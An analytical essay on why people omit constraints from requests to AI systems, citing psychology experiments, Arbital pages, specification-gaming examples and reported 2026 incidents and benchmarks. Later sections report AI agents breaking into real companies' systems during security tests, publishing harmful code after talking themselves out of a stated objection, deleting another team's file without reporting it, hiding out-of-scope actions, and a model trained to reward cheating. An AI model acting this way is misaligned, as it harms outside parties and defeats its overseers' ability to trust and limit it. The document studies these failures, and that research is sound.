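The two explanations' predictions differ most for people who write to the robot without having read the story. A small rise in that group would fit both explanations, since thinking of a robot may make people search harder for dangers. A large rise would be strong evidence against the premise that people forbid only what they imagine unprompted.

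### Imagining an opponent

The premise that value, habit and function limit which options people think of rests mainly on the experiments with meals, months and tack boxes. *Missing the weird alternative*, a page from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, applies a similar idea to people who propose goals for a very capable AI. In its example, someone trying to open a stuck jar does not think of dynamite, because searching among options they would hate wastes effort. The page also suggests that people rarely search among weird options, meaning those that break generalisations from ordinary life, unless they deliberately try to.

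Suppose a designer wants an AI to produce smiles and expects it to do so by making people happy. Turning all available matter into microscopic smiley faces would produce far more smiles than that. Arbital describes such cases with symbols that correspond roughly to the sets A, K, C and E. In the table, a policy is a plan of action.

| Symbol | Meaning on the Arbital page | Nearest equivalent here |
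|---|---|---|
| U | the goal proposed for the AI, as a function that scores outcomes | K, the stated goal and limits |
| V | the values by which people judge the result | what decides whether an action is in E |
| W | what a person intuitively wants, which is related to V | the filter that decides what enters C |
| π₁ | the good policy that the proposer expects | an action in A(K), C and E |
| π₀ | a policy that scores higher on U and lower on V | an action in A(K) but in neither C nor E |

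The match is inexact in two ways. First, a solver maximising U would prefer π₀ to π₁, whereas K only leaves π₀ open. Second, V stands for people's values in general, whereas E depends on one author, who might accept something most people would condemn.

Arbital raises an obvious objection to its own account, which is that people do search among options they dislike. Chess players routinely look for the opponent's best move, though it is the one they least want to see, and homeowners lock the back door because they have considered how a burglar might get in.

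The reply is that seeing a position from the opponent's side takes an extra mental step, which someone who feels warmly towards an AI may not take. The ability may also have a limited range. People readily imagine an opponent who wants them to lose, or an AI that hates them, but nobody in our evolutionary past wanted a world of microscopic smiley faces. Arbital infers that the brain has trouble modelling a goal that no person has held.

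The first half of the reply is plausible for ordinary requests. A chess player knows that the opponent is hostile, has complete rules for the possible moves, and can find the opponent's goal by reversing their own. Nothing prompts a householder to look for harmful actions when the householder and a helper both want the candle on the wall. Switching sides also does not seem to remove the filter entirely, since people asked for their least wanted meal still thought of many meals they liked.

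The claim about goals that no person holds has less support. For some two thousand years, people have enjoyed stories about disastrously literal wishes, such as King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Evidently they can imagine a power that grants a request literally and ignores its purpose. Still, thinking of such a disaster for one's own request may be much harder than enjoying one that an author has already invented.

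The premise could also become impossible to refute, because whenever someone thinks of a terrible option, a defender can say that the person must have been using perspective-taking. An experiment would have to control perspective-taking in advance, for example by asking some people what a helper who resents them might do with the candle, and others what a helper who cares only about wax might do. If Arbital is right, people should list the spiteful acts more easily than the indifferent ones.

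Arbital's evidence consists of cases in which critics say the proposer overlooked a weird alternative. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that AIs should maximise their gains in compressing sensory data, which he thought would motivate art and science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that such an AI might build devices that encrypt a stream of ones or zeros and then reveal the key. The stream would look random, and so be impossible to compress, until the key made almost all of it redundant. The AI would then make an enormous gain in compression without doing any art or science. This is a good example, but it comes from one side of a dispute and cannot show what Schmidhuber had considered.

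The page also offers explanations that don't involve a filter. A designer may notice that making people happy would produce smiles and stop there, forgetting to ask whether anything would produce more. Arbital suggests that this fits the cases better, since the designers seem not to have searched at all. According to the page, people who had simply missed an option should change their minds quickly when someone points it out, yet designers often resist, perhaps because they are defending a plan they find convenient. A householder has less to defend and would probably say "of course" about the curtain, so householders are better subjects than AI theorists for testing the premise.

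### Which limits the argument predicts

The claim that omitted limits cluster around bad and odd actions is trivial if it is only about counts, because there are many more of those actions to forbid. Suppose a task has 900 possible odd violations and 100 familiar ones, and an author forbids a random 1% of each. The author leaves out 891 odd violations and 99 familiar ones, so 90% of the omissions concern odd actions even though both kinds were omitted at the same rate. The argument is interesting only as a claim that people omit a larger share of the limits on odd actions than of the limits on familiar ones.

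The table sorts unwritten constraints by kind to show where that prediction is strong. The examples are invented, and the last column is a judgement based on the premises.

| Kind of limit | Request | Violation | Does the argument predict the omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual use of an object | "Prop the door open" | wedging it with a violin | yes, strongly |
| Integrity of a test or measure | "Get the room to 20 degrees on the thermometer" | holding the thermometer near a lamp | yes, strongly |
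| Moral or legal limit | "Get me into Saturday's sold-out concert" | forging a ticket | yes, but so does economy |
| Side effect | "Clean the paintbrushes" | tipping the solvent into the fish pond | partly |
| Boundary of the task | "Find out why my phone bill is so high" | switching to another phone company | weakly |

The violin is the best case because every filter makes its owner less likely to think of using it on a door. The owner values it, has never used it that way, and thinks of it as something to play. Unlike forged tickets or fish ponds, the violin is also a case where the experiments on functional fixedness apply directly.

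The argument applies to thermometers as well as violins, although people may not think of a measurement as an object with a function. A thermometer is for finding out how warm a room is, so someone who reads the dial as a fact about the room will not think to forbid an unusual use such as warming the thermometer itself. The prediction fails when the people writing the instructions have met cheats before. Examination boards write pages of rules about phones and notes because generations of candidates have tried using them, so the boards now routinely do the kind of perspective-taking that the chess player does.

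Moral and legal limits are a poor test of whether people leave constraints unwritten because they never considered the options. Immoral acts may well not come to mind, but people also have good reason not to mention them, since the law forbids forgery whether or not a request does. Theft and fraud are easy to imagine, and people already use locks to prevent theft.

The filter only partly explains why people leave out limits on side effects. The person with the paintbrushes may never picture the pond because their attention is on the brushes, not because pouring solvent into it would be bad or strange. A task can also have hundreds of side effects, so nobody could list them all even after thinking of them. The argument predicts that requests will omit most of these limits, but it is little help in identifying which ones.

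Overstepping a task's boundary is often neither bad in itself nor odd. Many people switch phone companies, and a helper who did this for someone might expect thanks. The person writing the task probably leaves the boundary out because it is hard to draw. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents with incomplete instructions, advises users to spell out such boundaries, since an agent allowed to read a report might otherwise open the records behind it or change the system that produced it. Most people could imagine an assistant opening those records, but they have not decided whether they would mind.

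Some omissions fit none of these kinds. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) gives the example of a developer who writes detailed instructions for an AI trip adviser. The instructions cover its tone, avoiding transactions and clearing up ambiguities, but not whether it should warn travellers about the weather or remind them of visa rules. Here the adviser causes harm by *not* doing something. Research on which actions come to mind does little to explain this, because a missing reminder is not an action that anyone needs to imagine. Such unwritten requirements may be just as common as unwritten limits, and they need a different explanation.

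### Fixed expectations of a chatbot

*Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how fixed expectations shape requests. In this study, the object with a usual function is the chatbot itself. Someone who has used search engines for years may treat a chatbot as another search engine and never ask it to do anything else.

They recruited 540 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 450 after checks on attention and data quality, with 75 assigned to each of six tasks. One task was to rank the keto, vegan and Mediterranean diets, and another was to decide whether cities should use surveillance cameras. Participants reported how often they used ChatGPT, search engines and virtual assistants such as Alexa. They then judged how well ChatGPT could handle 18 kinds of request, from finding a familiar website to summarising information. Finally,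 they worked on their task with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes. They had to send at least four prompts and rate whether each reply met their expectations.

Past experience was only weakly related to what people expected. Frequent users of search engines had slightly lower expectations of ChatGPT as a summariser, and frequent users of virtual assistants had slightly lower expectations of it for step-by-step instructions. The paper lists eight such correlations, all between 0.09 and 0.13 in size, so each accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in expectations. It describes them as significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but a correlation of 0.1 among 450 people has a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction. It is very unlikely to remain significant after a correction that covers all 54 request-tool pairings. Chance would produce about three correlations of this size among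 54.

The differences in behaviour were larger. The table gives medians. A similarity of 1 would mean that a prompt practically repeated the task's wording.

| Measure | Never or occasional users | Weekly users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length, by ChatGPT use | 59 characters | 36 | 45 |
| Prompt length, by search engine use | 23 characters | 37 | 60 |
| Similarity of second prompt to the task, by ChatGPT use | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
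| Similarity of second prompt to the task, by search engine use | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people carry habits over from older tools. On their account, frequent searchers stay close to the given wording and revise their prompts in small steps, while people who know ChatGPT well vary their prompts more. That may be right, but the study did not assign participants their search experience, and frequent searchers could differ in other ways, such as taking more care over paid work. The study has no measure of fixedness apart from past use, and its figures for past use conflict. One table puts 58% of participants in the groups that had never used ChatGPT or used it less than once a week, while the text gives 37%. This discrepancy matters because all the comparisons by past use depend on these groups.

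When a reply fell short of expectations, the next prompt tended to be longer and contain more distinct words. People evidently add detail once they see that something is missing. In a chat, they have only received one poor answer by then, but an agent with access to their files may already have deleted some.

Liu and colleagues did not record which limits people left out, so their study does not test the argument directly. But it suggests another way that fixedness could lead to omissions. People who write task descriptions may have too narrow an idea of A, the set of actions that the solver can take. Someone who thinks of an AI agent as a kind of search engine has no reason to write "don't email anyone", because search engines do not send email. They could omit this limit even if they were very good at imagining harm.

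### Solvers with a different filter, and longer lists of limits

The last premise, that a solver without the author's filter can reach the violations, is almost true by definition if "can" means only that the actions are feasible. Whether the solver *will* take one depends on how it chooses. A human helper mostly shares the author's filter. A machine that accepts the first adequate plan might stop at the wall bracket, as a person would. A solver that looks for the highest score is more dangerous. For example, if nothing limits the size of a smile, it would get the most smiles by making them tiny. Machines have already produced such violations, including the upturned Lego block. A system that has learned from human writing may have learned some of the human filter too, so the premise has to be tested separately for each kind of solver.

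Even if all four premises are true, the person writing a task description could respond by adding constraints. No AI has unlimited abilities, and constraints can raise the ability needed for a catastrophe beyond anything an early system has. This objection starts from a familiar exchange about AI risk. One person proposes a safe goal for a powerful AI, and another finds a catastrophic way to meet it. The first adds a constraint, the second finds a loophole, and after a few rounds both conclude that the exercise is hopeless. That conclusion follows only if the chance of catastrophe stays high however many constraints people add. If each constraint makes catastrophe harder to bring about, the exchange looks more like debugging a program.

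The objection is strongest for broad constraints. Suppose an AI must make at most a million paperclips, within a year, for under $10,000, without causing any human death. The cap on quantity removes the reward for turning the planet into paperclips. The deadline rules out decades of secret preparation. Since any plan to subdue billions of people would almost certainly kill someone, the rule about deaths blocks a vast number of plans that nobody has thought of. An author can write all of these constraints without imagining any violation in detail, so they are also an answer to the argument from unconsidered options.

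Lists of specific prohibitions do much worse. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI that aims to make people happy and plans to do so by giving them heroin. Its programmers penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, so it starts to design a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drug, it considers paying people to do so, and then running an advertising campaign. When they block these too, it finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates. Each ban removes one plan, and the best remaining plan is usually a similar one with the same fault.

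How much each ban reduces the risk of harm depends on how the solver chooses. Suppose 100 harmful actions and 100 acceptable ones all satisfy the request. A solver that picks at random does harm half the time. After the author bans 99 of the harmful actions, it does harm about 1% of the time (1 in 101), so the debugging picture is right in this case. Now suppose that every harmful action scores higher than the best acceptable one, and the solver always picks the highest score. It does harm every time, even after 99 bans. The risk falls only when the author finds and bans the last harmful action, which is probably the hardest to imagine.

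Arbital gives three conditions for this to happen: the solver must be searching for whatever meets its goal, it must lack a complete account of what people value, and the situation must be too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbouring plans. Household tasks generally meet the third condition, but noughts and crosses does not, because an author who bans the centre square can check that no other square plays the same role. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees in a comment on the page that a system built to maximise something subject to a list of exceptions "looks totally doomed". He expects sensible developers not to build one for that reason, so he doubts that the problem reveals much about the systems they will build.

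A further objection, from *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), is that any fixed statement of values, including a broad constraint, will stop fitting the world once an AI system has changed it. Suppose people require a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system may later become able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could then mean either that the explanations are clear or that they are accurate, and the original rule does not settle which. The argument is philosophical, and it has more force for abstract words like "transparent" or "consent" than for a spending cap of $10,000. Spizzirri accepts that stated values are very useful in practice, and claims only that they cannot make a system safe by themselves as its abilities grow.

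Arbital's preferred remedy is to let an AI use only the kinds of plan that people have actively approved. For the candle, the author would list acceptable methods instead of forbidden ones, and the solver would keep to C ∩ E, the actions that the author both thought of and accepts. This closes the whole dangerous gap, including the parts nobody could have imagined. But like a program that rejects anything its rules don't permit, it also excludes the tack-box shelf unless the author has thought of it.

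## When the solver searches where people do not

A solver that keeps to approved methods never reaches an action its author failed to imagine, but few machine solvers work this way. An *optimiser* is a procedure that looks for whatever scores highest on a stated objective. If R(a) is the score of action a, its target is

a* = argmax R(a), taken over every a in A.

Here a* is the feasible action with the highest score. The formula has no term for what an object is usually for, whether an action is decent, or whether anyone has done it before. These affect the choice only if the designer includes them in R. A person planning dinner thinks of steak because people have enjoyed it before, but an optimiser that starts from random movements has no past experience to guide its search.

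No practical optimiser examines every action in a large set A. It tries some actions, keeps those that score well and tries variations on them, so it mostly finds solutions that are easy to reach from where it started. It therefore also leaves out some actions, but there is no reason to expect these to be the same ones that people leave out.

### A block and a tower

In 2017, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one turned the red block over instead. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the arm earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, but only while it was not touching the block. If both blocks are equally tall and have no studs, turning the red block over raises its bottom face as high as stacking it would.

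| Position of the red block | Height of its bottom face |
|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 |
| Upright on the blue block | h |
| Upside down on the table | h |
| Upside down on the blue block | 2h |

Stacking the block and turning it over earn the same reward, and turning it over is easier. The arm turned it over, which did not earn the best score in the table. Like the householder who thinks of a wall bracket, the arm settled on a solution that was easy to find and good enough, but most people would not have thought of this one.

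Krakovna and colleagues name two requirements that the designers left out. The red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. The condition about not touching the block suggests that the designers had thought of one shortcut, holding the block in the air. Perhaps they missed the other, flipping the block over, because people usually call whichever side is underneath "the bottom", so raising it seems to require lifting the block. In the reward, "the bottom" meant one particular face, whichever way it pointed. This explanation resembles functional fixedness, but it is a guess about what the designers were thinking.

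*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects similar stories about programs that breed solutions by repeatedly copying the best performers with random changes. In one story from the 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks and selected those that moved fastest over the ground. He hoped for something like walking or crawling, but some evolved into tall, stiff towers that gained speed by falling over.

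Sims had omitted the limit that a creature's speed must not come from the height it started with. He fixed this by letting each creature collapse before he began measuring. In ordinary life, it is safe to assume that height takes time or work, since an animal has to grow and a tower has to be built. The simulation gave every body its height without either, so that assumption would have hidden the problem. Sims would surely have rejected the towers if someone had described them beforehand, which makes this an unwritten constraint. It also fits the prediction that people omit limits on odd actions, though again nobody recorded what he had considered.

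Both stories come from collections of surprising failures, so they show that these failures happen but not how often. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. A reward that worked for years can therefore fail when someone improves the solver, even if the task and its wording stay the same.

### Fixation in models trained on human text

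The arm and the creatures learned by trial and error alone. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a lot of human writing, which mentions boxes as containers far more often than as shelves. It might therefore pick up people's habits of thinking about objects.

Two studies from 2023 looked for such habits in the models of the time. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) used a round from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort a wall of 16 words into four groups of four. The setters include words that seem to belong together but don't. One wall contains "Churchill", "Marx" and "Castro", which wrongly suggest a group of historical figures. The contestants had solved 285 of the 494 walls in the test, while GPT-4 solved at most 7.

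To test whether the red herrings were to blame, Alavi Naeini and colleagues made two easier versions. In one, they swapped groups between walls at random, which broke up most of the deliberate traps. In the other, they built new walls from dictionary categories and synonyms, with no traps. The table gives GPT-4's results with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Version | Walls solved | Groups found |
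|---|---|---|
| Original walls | 6 | 239 |
| Groups swapped between walls | 59 | 595 |
| New walls without red herrings | 471 | 1,926 |

The swapped walls are the fairest comparison, because they require the same knowledge of British trivia as the originals. GPT-4 solved ten times as many walls when the traps were broken up, but it still failed on 88% of them, so it had other difficulties as well. A red herring makes a puzzle harder even for a solver with no fixation, because more groupings look right. Without human scores on the easier walls, it is hard to say whether the traps affected GPT-4 more than they affect people.

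The problems in *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) are closer to the candle problem. GPT-4 generated 1,683 everyday problems, and people then checked them. Of the 1,306 that were solvable, 1,073 required using an object in a way its makers had not intended, such as rolling dough with a wine bottle. On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen human answer was correct 65.1% of the time. Most of the models scored between 35% and 42%, and none reached the human figure.

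Tian and colleagues found that, averaged over several attempts at each problem, people were slightly worse than GPT-4 at finding a solution that worked, which the researchers tentatively attribute to functional fixedness. GPT-4's overall score suffered mainly because it kept offering solutions to problems that had none. In 200 of its unworkable answers, the most common mistake (42.4%) was to use a tool in a way that could not succeed, such as stapling tape to a broken pair of glasses. GPT-4 was proposing too many uses for objects, the opposite of functional fixedness, in which a solver sees too few.

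However, the study had no control like Duncker's empty boxes, so its scores cannot separate fixedness from the problems' general difficulty. *CreativityBench* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier tests for often measuring planning and general reasoning more than the discovery of a new use.

Later models still fall back on familiar patterns, though the clearest evidence concerns procedures more than objects. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) examined models trained to reason at length before answering. On well-known types of maths problem and logic puzzle, they sometimes replaced a stated condition with the one in the familiar version, even when they had understood the stated one. Luchins saw something similar in his water jar experiments. A fixated solver therefore isn't necessarily safe, because habit can make it ignore even a limit that the author wrote down.

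*MedEinst* (2026) looked for the same effect in medical diagnosis, using cases in which a subtle detail should overturn the obvious answer. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed ordinary cases better than weaker models did, but had a significantly higher "bias trap rate" of 60.9%. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that they respond to how a problem looks rather than what it requires. All nine answered without extended reasoning, so the finding may not apply to agents that work through a task at length.

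*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that current models can often recall what a tool is commonly used for, but have more trouble working out from an object's shape and material what else it could do, such as cutting parcel tape with the serrated edge of a key. This could look like functional fixedness, but the cause may be poor understanding of physical things, whereas an adult who fails the candle problem already knows that a box can hold up a candle.

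Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared the breadth of people's and models' ideas. They had 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each propose ten fitness products, one after another. They then sorted every idea into 28 categories covering the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. Each idea could add up to three new categories to a participant's list. People added an average of 1.020 per idea and GPT-4o added 1.023, so the model's new ideas differed from its earlier ones about as little as people's did.

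People's first ideas were more varied than the models'. In random groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, and those from ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026, the figure fell to 4.2. Sessions of one model all start from the same training and lack the differences in life experience found among people. Asking a model the same question a thousand times may therefore explore less than asking a thousand people.

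This narrowness is easy to reduce, though. Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o session an invented persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The sessions then covered 208 combinations of categories, the same number as the people did. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) discusses another method, in which the model first writes short titles, then revises them to be bolder and more varied before filling in the details. This widens the range of a model's ideas within a session but has essentially no effect on the range of people's ideas.

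Language models thus seem to inherit something like human fixation, but a few words can change this default. When a householder and a model work on the same request, the householder may keep thinking of wall brackets even when told to "be creative", while a model with a suitable prompt moves on to options the householder has never considered.

### How reinforcement learning could loosen the filter

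Prompts are not the only thing that can change a model's defaults. After learning from text, most current models go through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the results, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Designers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Let π₀(a) be the probability that the original model takes action a, and let τ set the strength of the penalty. The trained model that best balances the two has

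π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(R(a)/τ).

Here π₀ contains whatever filter the model learned from human writing, and the second factor contains the reward. Suppose the original model takes an odd shortcut once in 1,000 attempts and uses the ordinary method otherwise, so the odds of the shortcut are 1 to 999. If the shortcut scores D points more than the ordinary method, training multiplies those odds by e^(D/τ). When D is seven times τ, the multiplier is about 1,097, so the trained model takes the shortcut more than half the time.

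People usually consider only a few options, but a model may make 10,000 attempts in training. An action with a probability of 0.001 per attempt is then almost certain to occur at least once. Training can reward only actions the model tries, and if this one earns a high score, the model will take it more often.

If the scorer detects and penalizes the shortcut, D is negative and training strengthens the inherited filter. If the two methods score the same, the odds do not change. The hypothesis is therefore that reinforcement learning weakens the filter wherever an odd action scores higher, even if it does so only because the designers forgot to rule it out. To test this directly, researchers could record the options a model considers before and after such training, and compare tasks with and without a loophole.

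The available evidence is less direct. Some comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which Anthropic investigated why its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic also simulated a separate incident, in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that rewarded cheating, carried out the simulated attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

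This is good evidence that training can change which actions a model will take, but weaker evidence about which actions it can come up with, because notes supposedly left in the simulation by other agents explained how to carry out the attack. The instructions also said that using an unrelated weakness would not count, so the variant was not exploiting a simple omission from them.

Other results suggest a stronger filter. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people who score a model's answers may favour familiar ones and so train the model to give typical answers. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is also why GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were narrower. Anthropic also measured how often its models recognised a constraint during training and then justified breaking it. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% of attempts early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it, and the rate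 did not rise in the other models.

The behavior that training rewards seems to matter more than the training method. Anthropic gave one version of Mythos 5 extra tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and rewarded it for accepting failure. This version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of how far a model twists evidence to justify its actions, while the released version averaged 4.1. Reinforcement learning may therefore cause loosening, but it doesn't have to.

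### Break-ins during security tests

The four incidents, which involved four Claude models, are rare examples of an omitted limit causing real harm. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. The models reached real organisations' systems and broke into them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

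None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look. The testers would certainly have agreed that the model should not break into real companies, but they did not write that limit down. They believed the model could not reach the internet, so they saw no reason to forbid attacks on outsiders.

The mistake was about A, the set of feasible actions. It is similar to the mistake made by the user who thinks of an agent as a search engine and so never writes "don't email anyone." We can explain it without appealing to a dislike of bad options or to an object's usual function. The incidents therefore support the general claim that authors omit limits on actions they have ruled out in their own minds, but not the more specific claim that value and habit lead them to rule those actions out.

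The false statement about the internet also caused harm. The testers meant it to describe the set-up, but some of the models used it as a reason to treat whatever they could reach as part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and judged that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The September assessment put more of the blame on the models and tested the effect of such a statement. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. With it, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three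 of its own turns came in between.

Writing a limit down helps a good deal, but a model may still break it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) separately tested 22 models on security tasks and found that prompts forbidding cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% at best. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation with a stated scope, the model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. These failures are serious, but they are a different problem from an author leaving the rule out.

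A model can recognize the objection to a harmful action and still take it, so the lack of a human filter may not fully explain violations. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was a simulation. Researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions.

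Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional one. The model acted against the company in 69% of replays of the run. Adding a record that showed a long-established business hardly changed this rate (67%), but a notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. In the notation, Opus 4.7 had misjudged E. Some of Knoblich's students may have made the opposite error, assuming a move was forbidden when the experimenter would have accepted it.

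Persistence may explain why a solver searches where people do not better than imagination does. Opus 4.7 worked on its permitted target for about 1,800 actions before it turned to the real company. Once a solver has used up the ordinary options, only unusual ones remain, and people rarely get that far. According to Anthropic's July account, a human participant who went to as much trouble as Mythos 5 did would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

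An agent that cannot stop is especially likely to reach that point. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and during the same run it broke into an outside system. In replays of another incident, researchers offered an internal research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty. It took the offer every time, within four turns of its target disappearing. Besides omitting a prohibition, the testers had failed to provide a working way to say that the task could not be done.

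### Cheating rates

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often AI agents cheat than incidents do. The security company Gray Swan launched one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It tests 20 models on ordinary tasks and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

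In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent broke an unwritten constraint on side effects if its instructions didn't mention other teams' files, or an explicit rule if they told it to leave those files alone. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't sort the cheating into these two kinds or use the cheating rates as evidence about unwritten constraints.

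The rate of cheating depends heavily on the solver. Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model, cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both models learned from human writing, so learning from it does not by itself determine how a model behaves when a shortcut is available. The difference could come from later training, general ability or both.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases from actual use and testing in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores how far each agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope and how far it went to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree. An agent that hides an action has probably recognised that someone would object to it, so these 25 cases are poor examples of a solver that failed to see a limit. The scores do not show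 whether the user had written the limit down or had ever thought of it.

Comparisons between models would be much more useful if a benchmark stated which limits it leaves unwritten. But a benchmark can only test for violations that someone has already imagined. Gray Swan's test included deleting the shared file because its designers had seen that an agent might do it, and a real user asking for more disk space may not have foreseen that.

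## Getting people to state the constraints they omitted

An agent that needs to free up disk space could first ask the user whether the instructions leave anything out. To answer well, the user has to notice that something is missing. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe experiments they first published in 1978 on how well people notice omissions.

### Asking whether anything is missing

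The experiments used a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches, to show why a car might not start. The tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh heading for all other problems. One group of college students saw the whole tree, and two groups saw versions with three branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading.

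Students who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". The table compares the share students gave that category with the share it should have received, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree. The last column shows how much of the missing branches' share the students moved there.

| Group | People | Belonged under "other" | Put under "other" | Missing share moved |
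|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | – | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 29 | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branches | 26 | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | – | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 16 | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. If the same happens with requests, a list of precautions with large gaps could make a job look safer than no list would.

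The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and the students who saw the same tree moved 16%. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

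The effect has several possible explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure where one category ends and so file a missing fault under a heading that remains. They may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, much as Grice's listeners expect a speaker to say enough. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found that the first was the main cause and the second contributed. Telling authors that their list may be incomplete therefore probably won't fix the problem.

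The participants only estimated percentages, however, and nobody pressed them to name another cause. Some might have thought of the ignition if they had tried.

### Two or three good ideas out of 25

*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarises a project in which Charles Gettys and his laboratory at the University of Oklahoma asked students to play representatives on a committee that had to solve the university's parking shortage. The students wrote down every action that came to mind, good or bad, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the answers, sorted them into a tree of general ideas and variations, and had other people rate how useful each one was.

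The typical student listed 11.2 actions, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. The pooled list contained 25 actions of that quality. About two-thirds of the students suggested a high-rise car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time, but only 7% thought of improving the campus trolley and bus services, the highest-rated idea.

Lack of effort does not seem to explain this. In a follow-up, some students could earn up to a dollar for each good action, and they did about as well as students who earned nothing extra. Students paid 50 cents for every action did somewhat better, but they too found only two or three of the good ones. Gettys asked the students how many good solutions they had missed. The median answers were between 2.5 and 3, but the true number was over 20. He compares the problem to high blood pressure because people who have it don't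 notice it.

A pooled list will always be longer than one person's, and some of the 25 actions were variations on others, so the comparison is demanding, though students who scored very high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for objects came close to the full list. The studies measured missed opportunities, which are in E \ C. Nobody asked the students to list disastrous ways of solving the parking problem, and they might have done better or worse at that.

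Taking a break from the problem does little to help. When students returned to a problem after a week, most of their new ideas elaborated on their old ones. Asking more people helps more. If 7% of people think of an idea, you need ten people working separately for an even chance that at least one will think of it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52).

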